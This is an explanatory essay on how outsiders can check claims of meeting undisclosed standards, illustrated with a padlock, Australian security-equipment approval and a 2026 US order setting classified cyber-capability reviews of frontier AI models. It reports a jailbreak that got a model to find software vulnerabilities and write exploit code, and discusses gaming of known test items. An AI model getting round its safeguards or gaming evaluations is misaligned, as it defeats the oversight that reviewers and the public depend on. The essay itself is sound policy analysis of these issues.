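# How outsiders can verify compliance with regulatory standards that are not disclosed

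## What is claimed when someone says they meet a secret standard?

A standard is a set of requirements for judging a product, process or organisation. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that something meets the requirements specified for it. Each requirement is a criterion. A criterion that sets a level on some measure, such as the pressure a water pipe must withstand, is a threshold.

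Anyone can read most standards, and the international definition that Carnahan and Phelps use assumes this, but some standards are secret. The Security Construction and Equipment Committee (SCEC), which approves locks, doors and alarm equipment for Australian government buildings, withholds its criteria on grounds of national security, according to its *Product Evaluation Program* (2013). In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register, directs agencies to assess the cyber capabilities of AI models by a classified process. When a company or an agency announces that something meets a secret standard, outsiders learn the result but can't read the requirements behind it. The question is how much they can still establish, and how.

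### Claimant, reviewer, outsider

The claimant is whoever says that a thing complies, usually its maker or operator. The reviewer applies the standard and gives the verdict. The outsider, who may be a customer, researcher, legislator, rival or citizen, has to decide whether to believe that verdict without seeing the standard. Accountants use nearly the same division. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the local edition of an international standard for assurance work other than the audit of accounts, every engagement has at least a responsible party, a practitioner who does the checking, and intended users. "Outsider" is broader than "intended user" because it includes people the verdict may not have been meant for, such as a rival.

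One body can hold several of these positions. A firm that tests its own lock and declares it sound is both claimant and reviewer. A government that writes a secret standard, tests products against it and buys those that pass is author, reviewer and customer, and it is also the claimant if a minister announces the result. A claimant can also be partly an outsider. SCEC's *Getting a product in the SEEPL* (Security Equipment Evaluated Product List) explains that the committee cannot give applicants the evaluation report on their own product because the report is classified, although the testers do pass on feedback. A lock maker that advertises its approval has therefore not read the full reasons for it.

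Suppose a manufacturer sells a padlock, the Model 7, and prints on the box that it passed the government's secret test for high-security locks. A warehouse owner is deciding whether to buy it.

### What can be secret

Secrecy about a standard is seldom total. The agency might hide the text but let the owner know which laboratory tested the Model 7 and that it passed. The owner still wouldn't know whether the requirements cover drilling and picking or only rust. Australia's SCEC comes close to this. It will not release its criteria, but it names the tester, ASIO-T4, a protective-security unit of the domestic intelligence agency. *SCEC approved products*, a page by the manufacturer ASSA ABLOY, lists padlocks and cylinders by the security level they reached.

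The agency might instead publish the whole text except for one number, such as the minimum number of minutes a lock must resist a skilled picker. The owner then knows what the laboratory measures but not the result required to pass.

The test items can be secret even when the rule and the number are public. Everyone may know that a lock has to resist attack for ten minutes, while only the laboratory knows which picks and drills it will use. A good reason for this secrecy is to prevent gaming, which means changing something so that it passes a test without gaining the quality the test is meant to measure. A maker who knows the tools can harden the lock against those tools and no others. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a paper on tests of AI capability, separates openness about test items from openness about procedures, governance and the evaluators' credentials. In its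 model, revealing the items makes a test less useful over time, while openness about the rest helps to keep it useful. Esposito and Zhang would therefore keep the questions in current use secret and publish the other information. This result follows from their assumptions about exposure and accountability, so the paper states the trade-off clearly but isn't evidence for it.

Australian agencies must engage an endorsed consultant for acceptance testing of the highest grade of alarm system. SCEC restricts access to the register of these consultants' names, but anyone can read that they hold a security clearance and renew their endorsement every five years.

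Finally, an agency could publish its standard, threshold and tools, and name its testers, but still keep the Model 7's results secret. More often, part of the result becomes public. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists the options for an AI company that has had an independent firm check whether it follows its own safety policy. The company can say nothing, acknowledge that a review occurred, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report, and it can tell different people different amounts.

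### Three claims in one

Someone who says the Model 7 lock complies is making three separate claims: that somebody reviewed it, that it passed, and that it will keep a burglar out.

If the box had said "tested under the government's high-security programme", the statement would have been true even if the lock had failed. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company might, at a minimum, disclose that a review took place, but it could do so as easily after a bad review as after a good one.

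The gap between passing a standard and being safe is larger. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which examines whether a company follows its safety framework, from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and how the company carries it out are enough to address the risk. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element. Even a pot that honestly passes may not be electrically safe. SCEC warns that it evaluates products only for their security function, not for safety, durability or efficiency. A careful buyer can find such gaps by reading a public standard, but because this one is secret, the warehouse owner cannot find out whether anyone tried bolt cutters.

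A little algebra makes the difficulty exact. Esposito and Zhang write a test score as

$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\epsilon}{B}$$

where $q$ is the quality that people care about, $\xi$ is systematic bias (gaming falls under this), $\epsilon$ is random noise and $B$ is the validity of the test. For a lock, let $s$ be the minutes it lasted on the bench and $q$ the minutes it would last against a real burglar. Given $q$, the variance of the score is $\mathrm{Var}(\xi) + \sigma_\epsilon^2/B^2$, where $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise. A better test shrinks the noise, but in this equation it does nothing about the bias.

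Now add a threshold $T$. A pass means that $s \geq T$, or

$$q + \xi + \frac{\epsilon}{B} \geq T.$$

An owner who knows $T$ and has some idea of the bias and the noise can estimate a rough minimum for $q$. An owner who knows none of these cannot, because any $q$, however poor, satisfies the inequality if the threshold is low enough or the bias is large enough. A pass against a secret threshold therefore doesn't, by itself, establish a minimum quality for the lock. It may still be good evidence of quality if the owner has grounds, independent of the pass, for thinking that the agency sets a demanding threshold and tests honestly.

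### The five checks

*Self Declaration and Attestation*, a NIST presentation (Merkel, 2021), reduces conformity assessment to four questions: how a thing should perform, how we know that it does, who says so, and what assurance we have that it still will next week. If the standard is public, a reader can look up the answer to the first question. If it is secret, an outsider has five things to check: whether the agency fixed the standard beforehand, whether reviewers applied it as written, whether those reviewers were competent and independent, whether they applied it to the thing actually in use, and whether the standard is adequate for its purpose. The maker of the Model 7 could fail any of these checks even if everything printed on the box were true.

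*Was the standard fixed beforehand?* Suppose the lock failed because it lasted four minutes when the threshold was five. Some months later the agency, short of suppliers, lowered the threshold to three and recorded the old result as a pass, so the maker could claim compliance. Revision is not suspicious in itself. In SEN's *SCEC Seeks Technical Assistance*, a trade-press interview, the head of the Australian testing body recalled having to redefine criteria for destroying stored information in the 2000s, as information density rose. Approvals can also outlast the programme that granted them. According to SCEC's *FAQ*, when the committee replaced its old catalogue, it moved products evaluated since March 2009 at the two highest security levels onto the new list without further testing. An outsider therefore needs a dated history of the standard. Lodging a copy with a notary before the test,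 and then every later version, would settle the question, and the notary could confirm the dates without publishing any of the text.

A claim to meet a secret standard implies that testers applied it as written, but they may not have. They might skip the cold-weather trial because the freezer is broken, or round four minutes fifty seconds up to five minutes. They may also let the maker repair a weakness and continue the test, which SCEC reserves the right to do at its discretion. That policy is sensible for a buyer who wants good locks, but outsiders can't tell a pass after repairs from a pass at the first attempt. Homewood and colleagues warn that grading a company against broad commitments also leaves the verdict open to interpretation. They describe an alternative in which each commitment is broken into specific controls that a reviewer can mark as implemented or not. Outsiders can ask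 for the full test record, including failed attempts and waivers. Stronger evidence would be a second team reaching the same verdict with the same standard and the same lock, without knowing the first team's result.

*Were the reviewers competent and independent?* The engineer who passed the Model 7 worked for its maker until last spring. He may have tested it impeccably, but the accountants' ethics code, as summarised in ISAE 3000, lists recent service with a client among the matters that bear on independence. The code requires independence in appearance as well as independence of mind, and appearance matters a great deal to outsiders because they can't inspect the engineer's mind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cooling-off period for people moving in either direction between AI companies and their auditors, and proposes that auditors disclose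 their financial relationships. SCEC charges applicants for testing whatever the outcome, which removes one motive for leniency. The engineer also needs to know about locks, and the usual evidence of competence is accreditation, in which another body assesses the assessors. The owner can look up the reviewers' careers if their names are public. Otherwise he has to rely on published rules about who may serve, and on somebody outside the agency who confirms that it follows them.

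*Was the tested product the same as the one in use?* The maker could send the laboratory a Model 7 with a hardened steel shackle and sell one with a cheaper shackle. SCEC guards against this by approving only products identical to the sample it received, and its approvals generally expire after two years for software, three for firmware and five for hardware. Approval can also depend on how the product is used. One condition in SCEC's *Certificate of Approval* for a high-security cylinder is a unique key with only two copies issued, so the same cylinder with ten keys in circulation falls outside the approval. AI systems change much faster than locks, and Brundage and colleagues note that an audit conclusion about one can become misleading within days or weeks. This check requires an identifier that links the tested sample to the goods on sale, together with surveillance, meaning repeated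 checks after approval. For example, Carnahan and Phelps describe how certifiers of American radio transmitters must obtain samples from the supplier or the marketplace and test them again. If the laboratory published a description of its sample, the warehouse owner could do part of this check himself by testing the shackle with a hacksaw, without seeing the standard.

*Is the standard adequate for its purpose?* A lock can pass all the checks so far and still be a poor one. Nick Dutton, chief executive of the lock company Brisant-Secure, says that two new methods of attack were discovered that could defeat most door locks, and that the British standards body then toughened its public standard, PAS24. Dutton has a commercial interest, and "most" is his estimate, but the sequence he describes is plausible. It means that a lock could comply fully with the old standard and still be defeated by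 a burglar who knew the new methods. Break-in records would be evidence of adequacy if they compared locks that passed with locks that did not, but they are available only after the break-ins. Outside experts could also try to defeat locks that had passed. The most direct evidence is the opinion of someone who knows how thieves work and has read the standard, which outsiders cannot do when the text is secret. The other four checks are easier in this respect, because a trustworthy intermediary can carry them out without disclosing the text.

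### Private evidence and private criteria

A verdict can be useful even when the evidence behind it is confidential. Financial auditors read ledgers and contracts that shareholders never see, then publish an opinion on which shareholders rely. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to be audited in the same way, by auditors who have deep access to non-public information and publish their conclusions. The reviewers Homewood and colleagues envisage might read board minutes and system logs and interview staff, all in confidence, to check a company against a safety framework it has already published. In cases like these, assessors judge private evidence against public criteria. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner should ordinarily accept an engagement only if the criteria will be available to the intended users, who need them to understand how the subject matter was measured.

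If the government publishes its lock standard, which requires a lock to resist hand tools for ten minutes, but the laboratory keeps its notes secret, the warehouse owner can still ask whether ten minutes is enough when the guard comes round every twenty minutes. He can also hire a locksmith to test the Model 7. If the locksmith opens it with a hand tool in six minutes, the maker will have to explain the result, and the laboratory may have to release its notes.

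If the criteria are also secret and the locksmith again opens the lock in six minutes, the maker can still reply that the lock passed the government's test. That may be true, since the threshold could be five minutes, or the test could have nothing to do with hand tools. The owner has learned something useful about the lock but almost nothing about whether the maker's claim is true, because he does not know what result would count against it.

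## What is secret in the US review of frontier AI models?

Outsiders can read the presidential order behind the US government's review of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, but not the tests, the threshold or the framework that officials drew up with the companies. A White House official denies that the government gives anyone permission to release a model.

### What the order sets up

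President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order doesn't define those capabilities, but the concern is that models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The departments also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could bring their models to the government.

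The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, makes the key decision after consulting other officials, but the order is unclear about what that decision covers. It gives the director "such a determination" just after a clause about determining the threshold, so the natural reading is that the director sets the threshold. The phrase could also refer to designating a particular model. A June letter from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, offers a third reading, in which the director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The ambiguity bears on whether reviewers apply the standard as written, because a director who designates models individually may be able to depart from the threshold, while one who only sets it has to accept what it implies for the next model.

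A participating developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, the 30 days run up to the partners' access, which comes before public release, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. News reports often describe the 30 days as running up to public release instead.

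The order gives trusted partners early access to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A partner might be an electricity company that uses the model to look for security flaws in its own systems. It may well report problems, but the order gives it no role in deciding whether a model is covered or fit for release. Everyone the order names as deciding or advising is a federal official, and it names no outside reviewer. A company's announcement that trusted partners have its model therefore does not show that the model has been independently reviewed.

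Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Section 5(c) provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer who thinks the NSA misjudged its model would therefore need some other law to sue under, and a customer would need one to demand the threshold.

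The threshold identifies models powerful enough for the government to want to examine them, and a model that exceeds it has not failed a test. The order does not state what a covered model must then show, or what officials should do if they object to what they find. Under the order alone, a developer that claimed to comply could mean only that it had taken part in the review.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for members of Congress, notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model" or make clear who does what in building the benchmark. It also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

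### Fewer public test reports

Outsiders used to be able to read some government test reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST within the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see the models' underlying capabilities.

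The government never published all of its model evaluations. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing. But CAISI did publish evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, which Budd's letter cites. Outsiders can use such reports to judge whether the evaluators are competent, even if the report on the model they care about stays private.

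On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story and described a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much of the work the public sees. On 26 June Budd wrote to two White House officials. He agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical and asked them to let CAISI continue its work and publish as much of its research as possible.

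### Two launches without a framework

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing for the framework under freedom-of-information law, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

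According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter to the company gave no specific details of the national security concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the directive. Almost everything outsiders know about the reasons for it therefore comes from Anthropic.

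Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Using it, they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same work, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique more than 99% of the time.

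If Anthropic's tests are right, several models already on sale can also find those vulnerabilities, so the ability to find them cannot have been the government's criterion. Officials may have had a different concern, such as what a hole in the safeguards implied about a model much stronger than the others. They may also have treated one company differently. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision entirely arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed thresholds. Outsiders cannot rule out any of these explanations without seeing the directive and the evidence behind it.

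The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it cleared Mythos for what Anthropic called a "set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure" (MLex, *Anthropic cleared to redeploy Mythos 5 to certain US organizations*, 2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), but he gave no measure of alignment.

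On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, then unreleased, to a small group of partners. Axios said this was the first time the government had made such a request of an American AI company before a release. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

The preview opened the next day to around 20 companies, and accounts of the government's role in choosing them differ. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them. Quartz (2026) quotes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".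 Altman's account, meant for employees, is harder to reconcile with OpenAI merely sending the government a list.

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, after more testing by CAISI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quotes a White House official, who replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

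### A finished framework that nobody published

The order set a deadline of 1 August for the framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the document with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Forlini found it unclear whether the text was final.

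The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Axios describes the threshold as classified too. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details of the framework. The White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but said the administration was not going to "broadcast" something to everyone merely for that reason. The administration could therefore choose to publish the framework without declassifying any tests.

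People briefed on the meeting described some of the framework's contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop*, they said its definition of a covered frontier model includes only closed-source systems that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a "national security risk", without making clear what either phrase means. Models under review would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review, with no single office in charge. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible, which would help with the fourth check, whether the model tested is the model in use.

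This definition doesn't match the order's. The order covers a model if it crosses a threshold of cyber capability, which can be measured, at least in principle. The reported definition depends on two vague phrases and on how the developer distributes the model. The framework may use the phrases as a loose description and leave the real decision to the classified threshold, in which case there is a hidden number that someone with clearance could check. Officials may instead decide case by case, with the threshold as only one consideration, which may leave little for anyone to check.

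The most important detail to emerge is that the review excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported this separately, so it doesn't rest on Axios's sources alone. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. The order contains no exemption for open models. An open model could score above the secret threshold and still escape review, even though its developer can't recall it or add safeguards to copies already downloaded. There may be a good argument for the exemption, for example that a voluntary American scheme couldn't reach foreign open models anyway. But it means outsiders can't assume that a model is weak because it wasn't reviewed.

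The table gives the status of each part of the review. "Withheld" means that someone in government has the information but has not released it, and "unknown" means that the information may not exist.

| Part of the review | Public | Reported | Withheld or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | They measure advanced cyber capabilities | | Withheld: tasks and scoring |
| Threshold | The NSA director decides after consultation | | Withheld: the level |
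| Models covered | Those that reach the threshold | Closed models only, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Unknown: how the two definitions fit together |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Secure storage, access logs, near-final versions | Withheld: the full terms |
| Reviewers | Federal agencies | Officials from several agencies, with no single office in charge | Unknown: who reviews each model, and their qualifications |
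| Trusted partners | Developers and officials choose them together | About 20 for the GPT-5.6 preview | Withheld: selection criteria and the names of those given Mythos 5 |
| Test results | | CAISI told to pause public reports | Withheld: findings on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Response to a bad result | The order authorises no licensing | | Unknown: whether any rule exists |

Little has changed since August. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that the freedom-of-information suit had produced 132 pages by mid-September, nearly all of them redacted. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was still asking which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing those models with foreign governments. Around the start of November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing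 Framework* reported that the National Cyber Director's office had declined to produce key documents. No full text of the framework appears to have been officially released or leaked since.

### What the companies have claimed

Anthropic has made the most definite claim about a government review. It wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both its old and its new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The researchers may well think so, but this is the company's account, and outsiders have no CAISI report to compare it with.

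The claim does badly on the first of the five checks because there is no sign that anyone had fixed a standard beforehand, and "extraordinarily strong" is praise rather than a level on a scale. In the same post, Anthropic says that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. Anthropic was only starting to draft a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Without a fixed standard, nobody can check whether CAISI applied one as written.

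There is better evidence of the reviewers' competence, since CAISI has done dozens of such reviews. Their independence is harder to judge. CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls and then lifted them. In the post that reports CAISI's agreement, Anthropic also promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators and to provide computing power for government testing. Evaluators may need both to test models properly, so this is not evidence that the verdict was lenient, but an auditor would have to disclose the arrangement and explain its terms.

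Anthropic's statement is most useful for the fourth check, because it specifies that CAISI tested the new safeguards as well as the old. But customers may soon be using a different version of the new classifier from the one CAISI tested, because it flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and Anthropic said it would keep refining it.

The 99% figure is limited evidence of adequacy because it concerns only one technique. Outsiders can at least attack the product, and Anthropic opened a programme for security researchers to submit jailbreaks. A researcher who found a serious one would show that the safeguards had a weakness but, like the locksmith with the Model 7, could not show that CAISI had misapplied its standard.

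The only evidence of a favourable verdict from the White House is an anonymous source, and the White House denies giving one. OpenAI claimed less than the source did. Altman said that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Outsiders can learn from this that officials looked at the model and that their comments had an effect, but not whether the changes were to the model, its safeguards or the launch plan, or whether anyone tested the result afterwards. OpenAI had said in June that companies and the government were operating before more concrete standards were final.

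Forlini reports that Google said in July that it had made a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber available to the government before release. Google made only the first of the three claims in the padlock example, that somebody had a look.

OpenAI makes a more checkable claim in its launch post. It says that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, does not cross the "Cyber Critical" threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the review and announced the result, so the review was not independent. But a security researcher who got the released model to build a complete exploit by itself would have evidence against the claim.

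### Is it voluntary?

The administration has given few reasons for the secrecy. The order does not explain why the benchmark is classified, but the requirement appears in a section about securing models with national security implications, so one can guess the reason. For the unclassified framework, officials have said little beyond the remark about not broadcasting things to everyone. Forlini could not determine whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside experts, or something else.

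The secrecy matters less if the scheme is truly voluntary, because an undisclosed arrangement between willing companies and an agency that helps them find security problems is not obviously a public standard. Section 3(c) supports the voluntary reading, as does OpenAI's description of its limited release as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation (Fortune, 2026). An analysis in Just Security also argues that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without an existing statutory power or a new law, and that the courts would quickly thwart an attempt. Before the order, even the James Madison Institute, a free-market critic of regulation, preferred that labs agree to share new models with CAISI a few weeks ahead of release, while warning that a regulatory choke point becomes a tool of political power.

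The opposing case is that companies have reason to fear refusing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the export controls on Anthropic work as an implicit threat behind every later request. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market. Conner allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to a president holding such power without public rules. He imagines officials secretly making one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and not the other's. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who calls the arrangement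 "soft compliance" and thinks a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

The text of the order supports the critics more than the administration's summary of it suggests. Section 3(c) prevents anyone from reading a licensing power into that section, but section 5(a) expressly preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order. A court might eventually reject that use, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes the export rules as a strained fit for AI models, but a later ruling would be little help to a company with ninety minutes to comply. The framework is therefore legally voluntary, but a company would still take a considerable risk by ignoring it. The best evidence against this conclusion would be a leading lab that refused a request,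 released its model and suffered no consequences, but the reporting on these episodes describes no such case.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that although the order rejects mandatory licensing, it creates what a licensing regime would need first, a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. If Congress later made review compulsory, the secret threshold could become a legal requirement without any outsider having examined it.

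Groups on the left and right object to the secrecy. In September, more than two dozen organisations wrote to the White House to ask it to publish the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort together with Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the other signatories include the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute, as well as the consumer groups Free Press and Public Citizen (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The signatories argue that secrecy will reduce public trust and could entrench the most powerful labs. Americans for Responsible Innovation had earlier compared the case to banking, where auditors outside the banks need to understand how regulators define a violation.

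*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy entrenches incumbents. This concern applies most clearly to smaller developers of closed models whose next release might be covered. They have to plan for a delay of unknown length without knowing whether their model is close to the threshold for review, while their largest rivals commented on the draft. Developers of open models have mostly not seen the framework, but on the reported terms it doesn't apply to them.

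Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what criteria it used to assess models and what justified the controls on Anthropic. Members of Congress have also introduced bills, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in the House and the AI Kill Switch Act. Conner describes both as early attempts and wants any law to require disclosure and judicial review whenever the government restricts a model.

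## Why would a regulator hide its criteria, and what does hiding them cost?

Regulators hide criteria for two main reasons. A firm under review could use a published test to pass without becoming any safer, and an attacker could learn from the criteria where a defence stops working. If the laboratory published a list of its drills, for example, the maker of the Model 7 padlock could use it to prepare for the test, and a burglar could use it to choose a drill.

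An agency's reason for hiding its criteria determines whom it must hide them from, and for how long. If it wants to prevent gaming, it must keep them from the claimant only until the test is over, and can then publish them and write new ones. If it wants to thwart attackers, it can share the criteria with a claimant it trusts, but must keep them from everyone else for as long as the weakness they reveal exists. White House officials went through their framework for frontier AI models with the companies whose models it covers, so they can't be withholding it from the public to stop those companies gaming it. Preventing gaming could still be a reason for keeping the classified tests secret.

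The administration's best argument for secrecy, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, is that sophisticated adversaries could use a published framework to learn what officials do and don't check. The administration has not made this argument publicly. The article argues that officials could still publish the outline without the tests, because an attacker gains little from knowing who conducts a review and on what timetable. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepts that officials should withhold details that could help someone mount a cyberattack, but sees no justification for hiding definitions such as "covered model". That seems right, because a set of hacking tasks might contain working attacks and a definition does not.

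Gaming is harder to reason about, because a secret test also changes the behaviour of firms that have no wish to cheat.

### The economics of a secret test

Edward Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) explains when secrecy helps. Suppose a school teaches ten topics and has time to examine two. Learning a topic takes a pupil effort $e$, and not knowing an examined topic brings a penalty $K$. If the school announces the two topics, the pupil learns them whenever $K > e$ and ignores the other eight. If it keeps them secret, each topic has a one-in-five chance of being examined, so the pupil learns all ten when $K/5 > e$ and none otherwise. Secrecy is therefore better when the penalty is more than five times the effort. When $e$ is between $K/5$ and $K$, announcing the topics is better, because the pupil learns two instead of none.

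*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), by Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, considers a worker with two tasks who knows which is easier and would put too much effort into that one. The employer wants both done, so it can choose at random between two pay schemes, each favouring a different task, without telling the worker which applies. A worker who dislikes risk will then hedge by working on both. But the worker bears more risk for the same total effort, and the employer has to pay for that.

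In both models, people know the possible topics or pay schemes, and only the draw is secret. Neither model describes a school that hides the syllabus itself.

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2020) study a regulator that tests banks. A bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows $\omega$, the value of the risky asset in a crisis, while the regulator has only a noisy estimate $s$ from its own model. The bank's gain from choosing the risky asset is $u(\omega)$ and society's is $v(\omega)$. These differ because others bear some of the losses when the bank gets into trouble.

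In the paper's example, the safe asset always pays $1, and the risky one pays $2 in normal times but only $\omega$, which is less than $1, in a crisis. Suppose that a crisis has a one-in-ten chance of happening, and that a bank left short of cash in one costs society a further $8.50. Then

$$u(\omega) = 0.8 + 0.1\omega, \qquad v(\omega) = 0.1\omega - 0.05.$$

The bank gains from the risky asset whatever $\omega$ is, but society gains only if $\omega$ is above 0.5.

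The regulator announces a threshold $s_p$, the bank chooses, and then the regulator runs the test. The safe asset always passes, while the risky one passes only if $s \geq s_p$. A bank that fails must switch to the safe asset and suffers a cost $c$, such as a fall in its share price. If the bank thinks it will pass with probability $p$, it chooses the risky asset when

$$p\,u(\omega) - (1-p)\,c \geq 0.$$

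If the regulator reveals its estimate beforehand, $p$ is either 0 or 1. The bank takes the risky asset whenever the estimate is high enough to pass, even if it knows that $\omega$ is only 0.2 and society will lose. In the model, gaming means that the bank ignores what it knows about the asset and considers only the test.

If the regulator keeps its estimate secret, the bank has to guess whether an asset will pass, knowing that better assets are more likely to. Let $c$ be 1. An asset with $\omega = 0.2$ and a 30% chance of passing gives the bank an expected payoff of $0.3 \times 0.82 - 0.7$, or about $-0.45$, so the bank avoids it, which is better for society. But an asset with $\omega = 0.6$, which is worth having, might have only a 50% chance of passing. Its expected payoff is $0.5 \times 0.86 - 0.5 = -0.07$, so the bank avoids it too. A sound business could therefore miss out on a loan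 because the bank is afraid of failing a test whose standard it doesn't know.

The regulator can reduce this fear by making the test easier. If a lower threshold raises the good asset's chance of passing to 60%, the bank's expected payoff becomes about 0.12 and the bank invests in it. The bad asset's chance of passing also rises, to 40%, but it is still not worth the risk. Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator free to set the threshold always does better by hiding its estimate than by revealing it in full.

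The result can change if the regulator can't adjust the threshold, because it then can't reassure a bank that has become too cautious. It can also change if one threshold has to serve very different banks, since a level that reassures a timid bank may not restrain a reckless one. If the differences are large enough, full disclosure can be better. Even a regulator that can choose the threshold freely may do best to reveal some information, such as whether its estimate is above or below a cutoff. According to the published version by Leitner and Williams (2023), this can happen when banks have a high appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls are not very costly.

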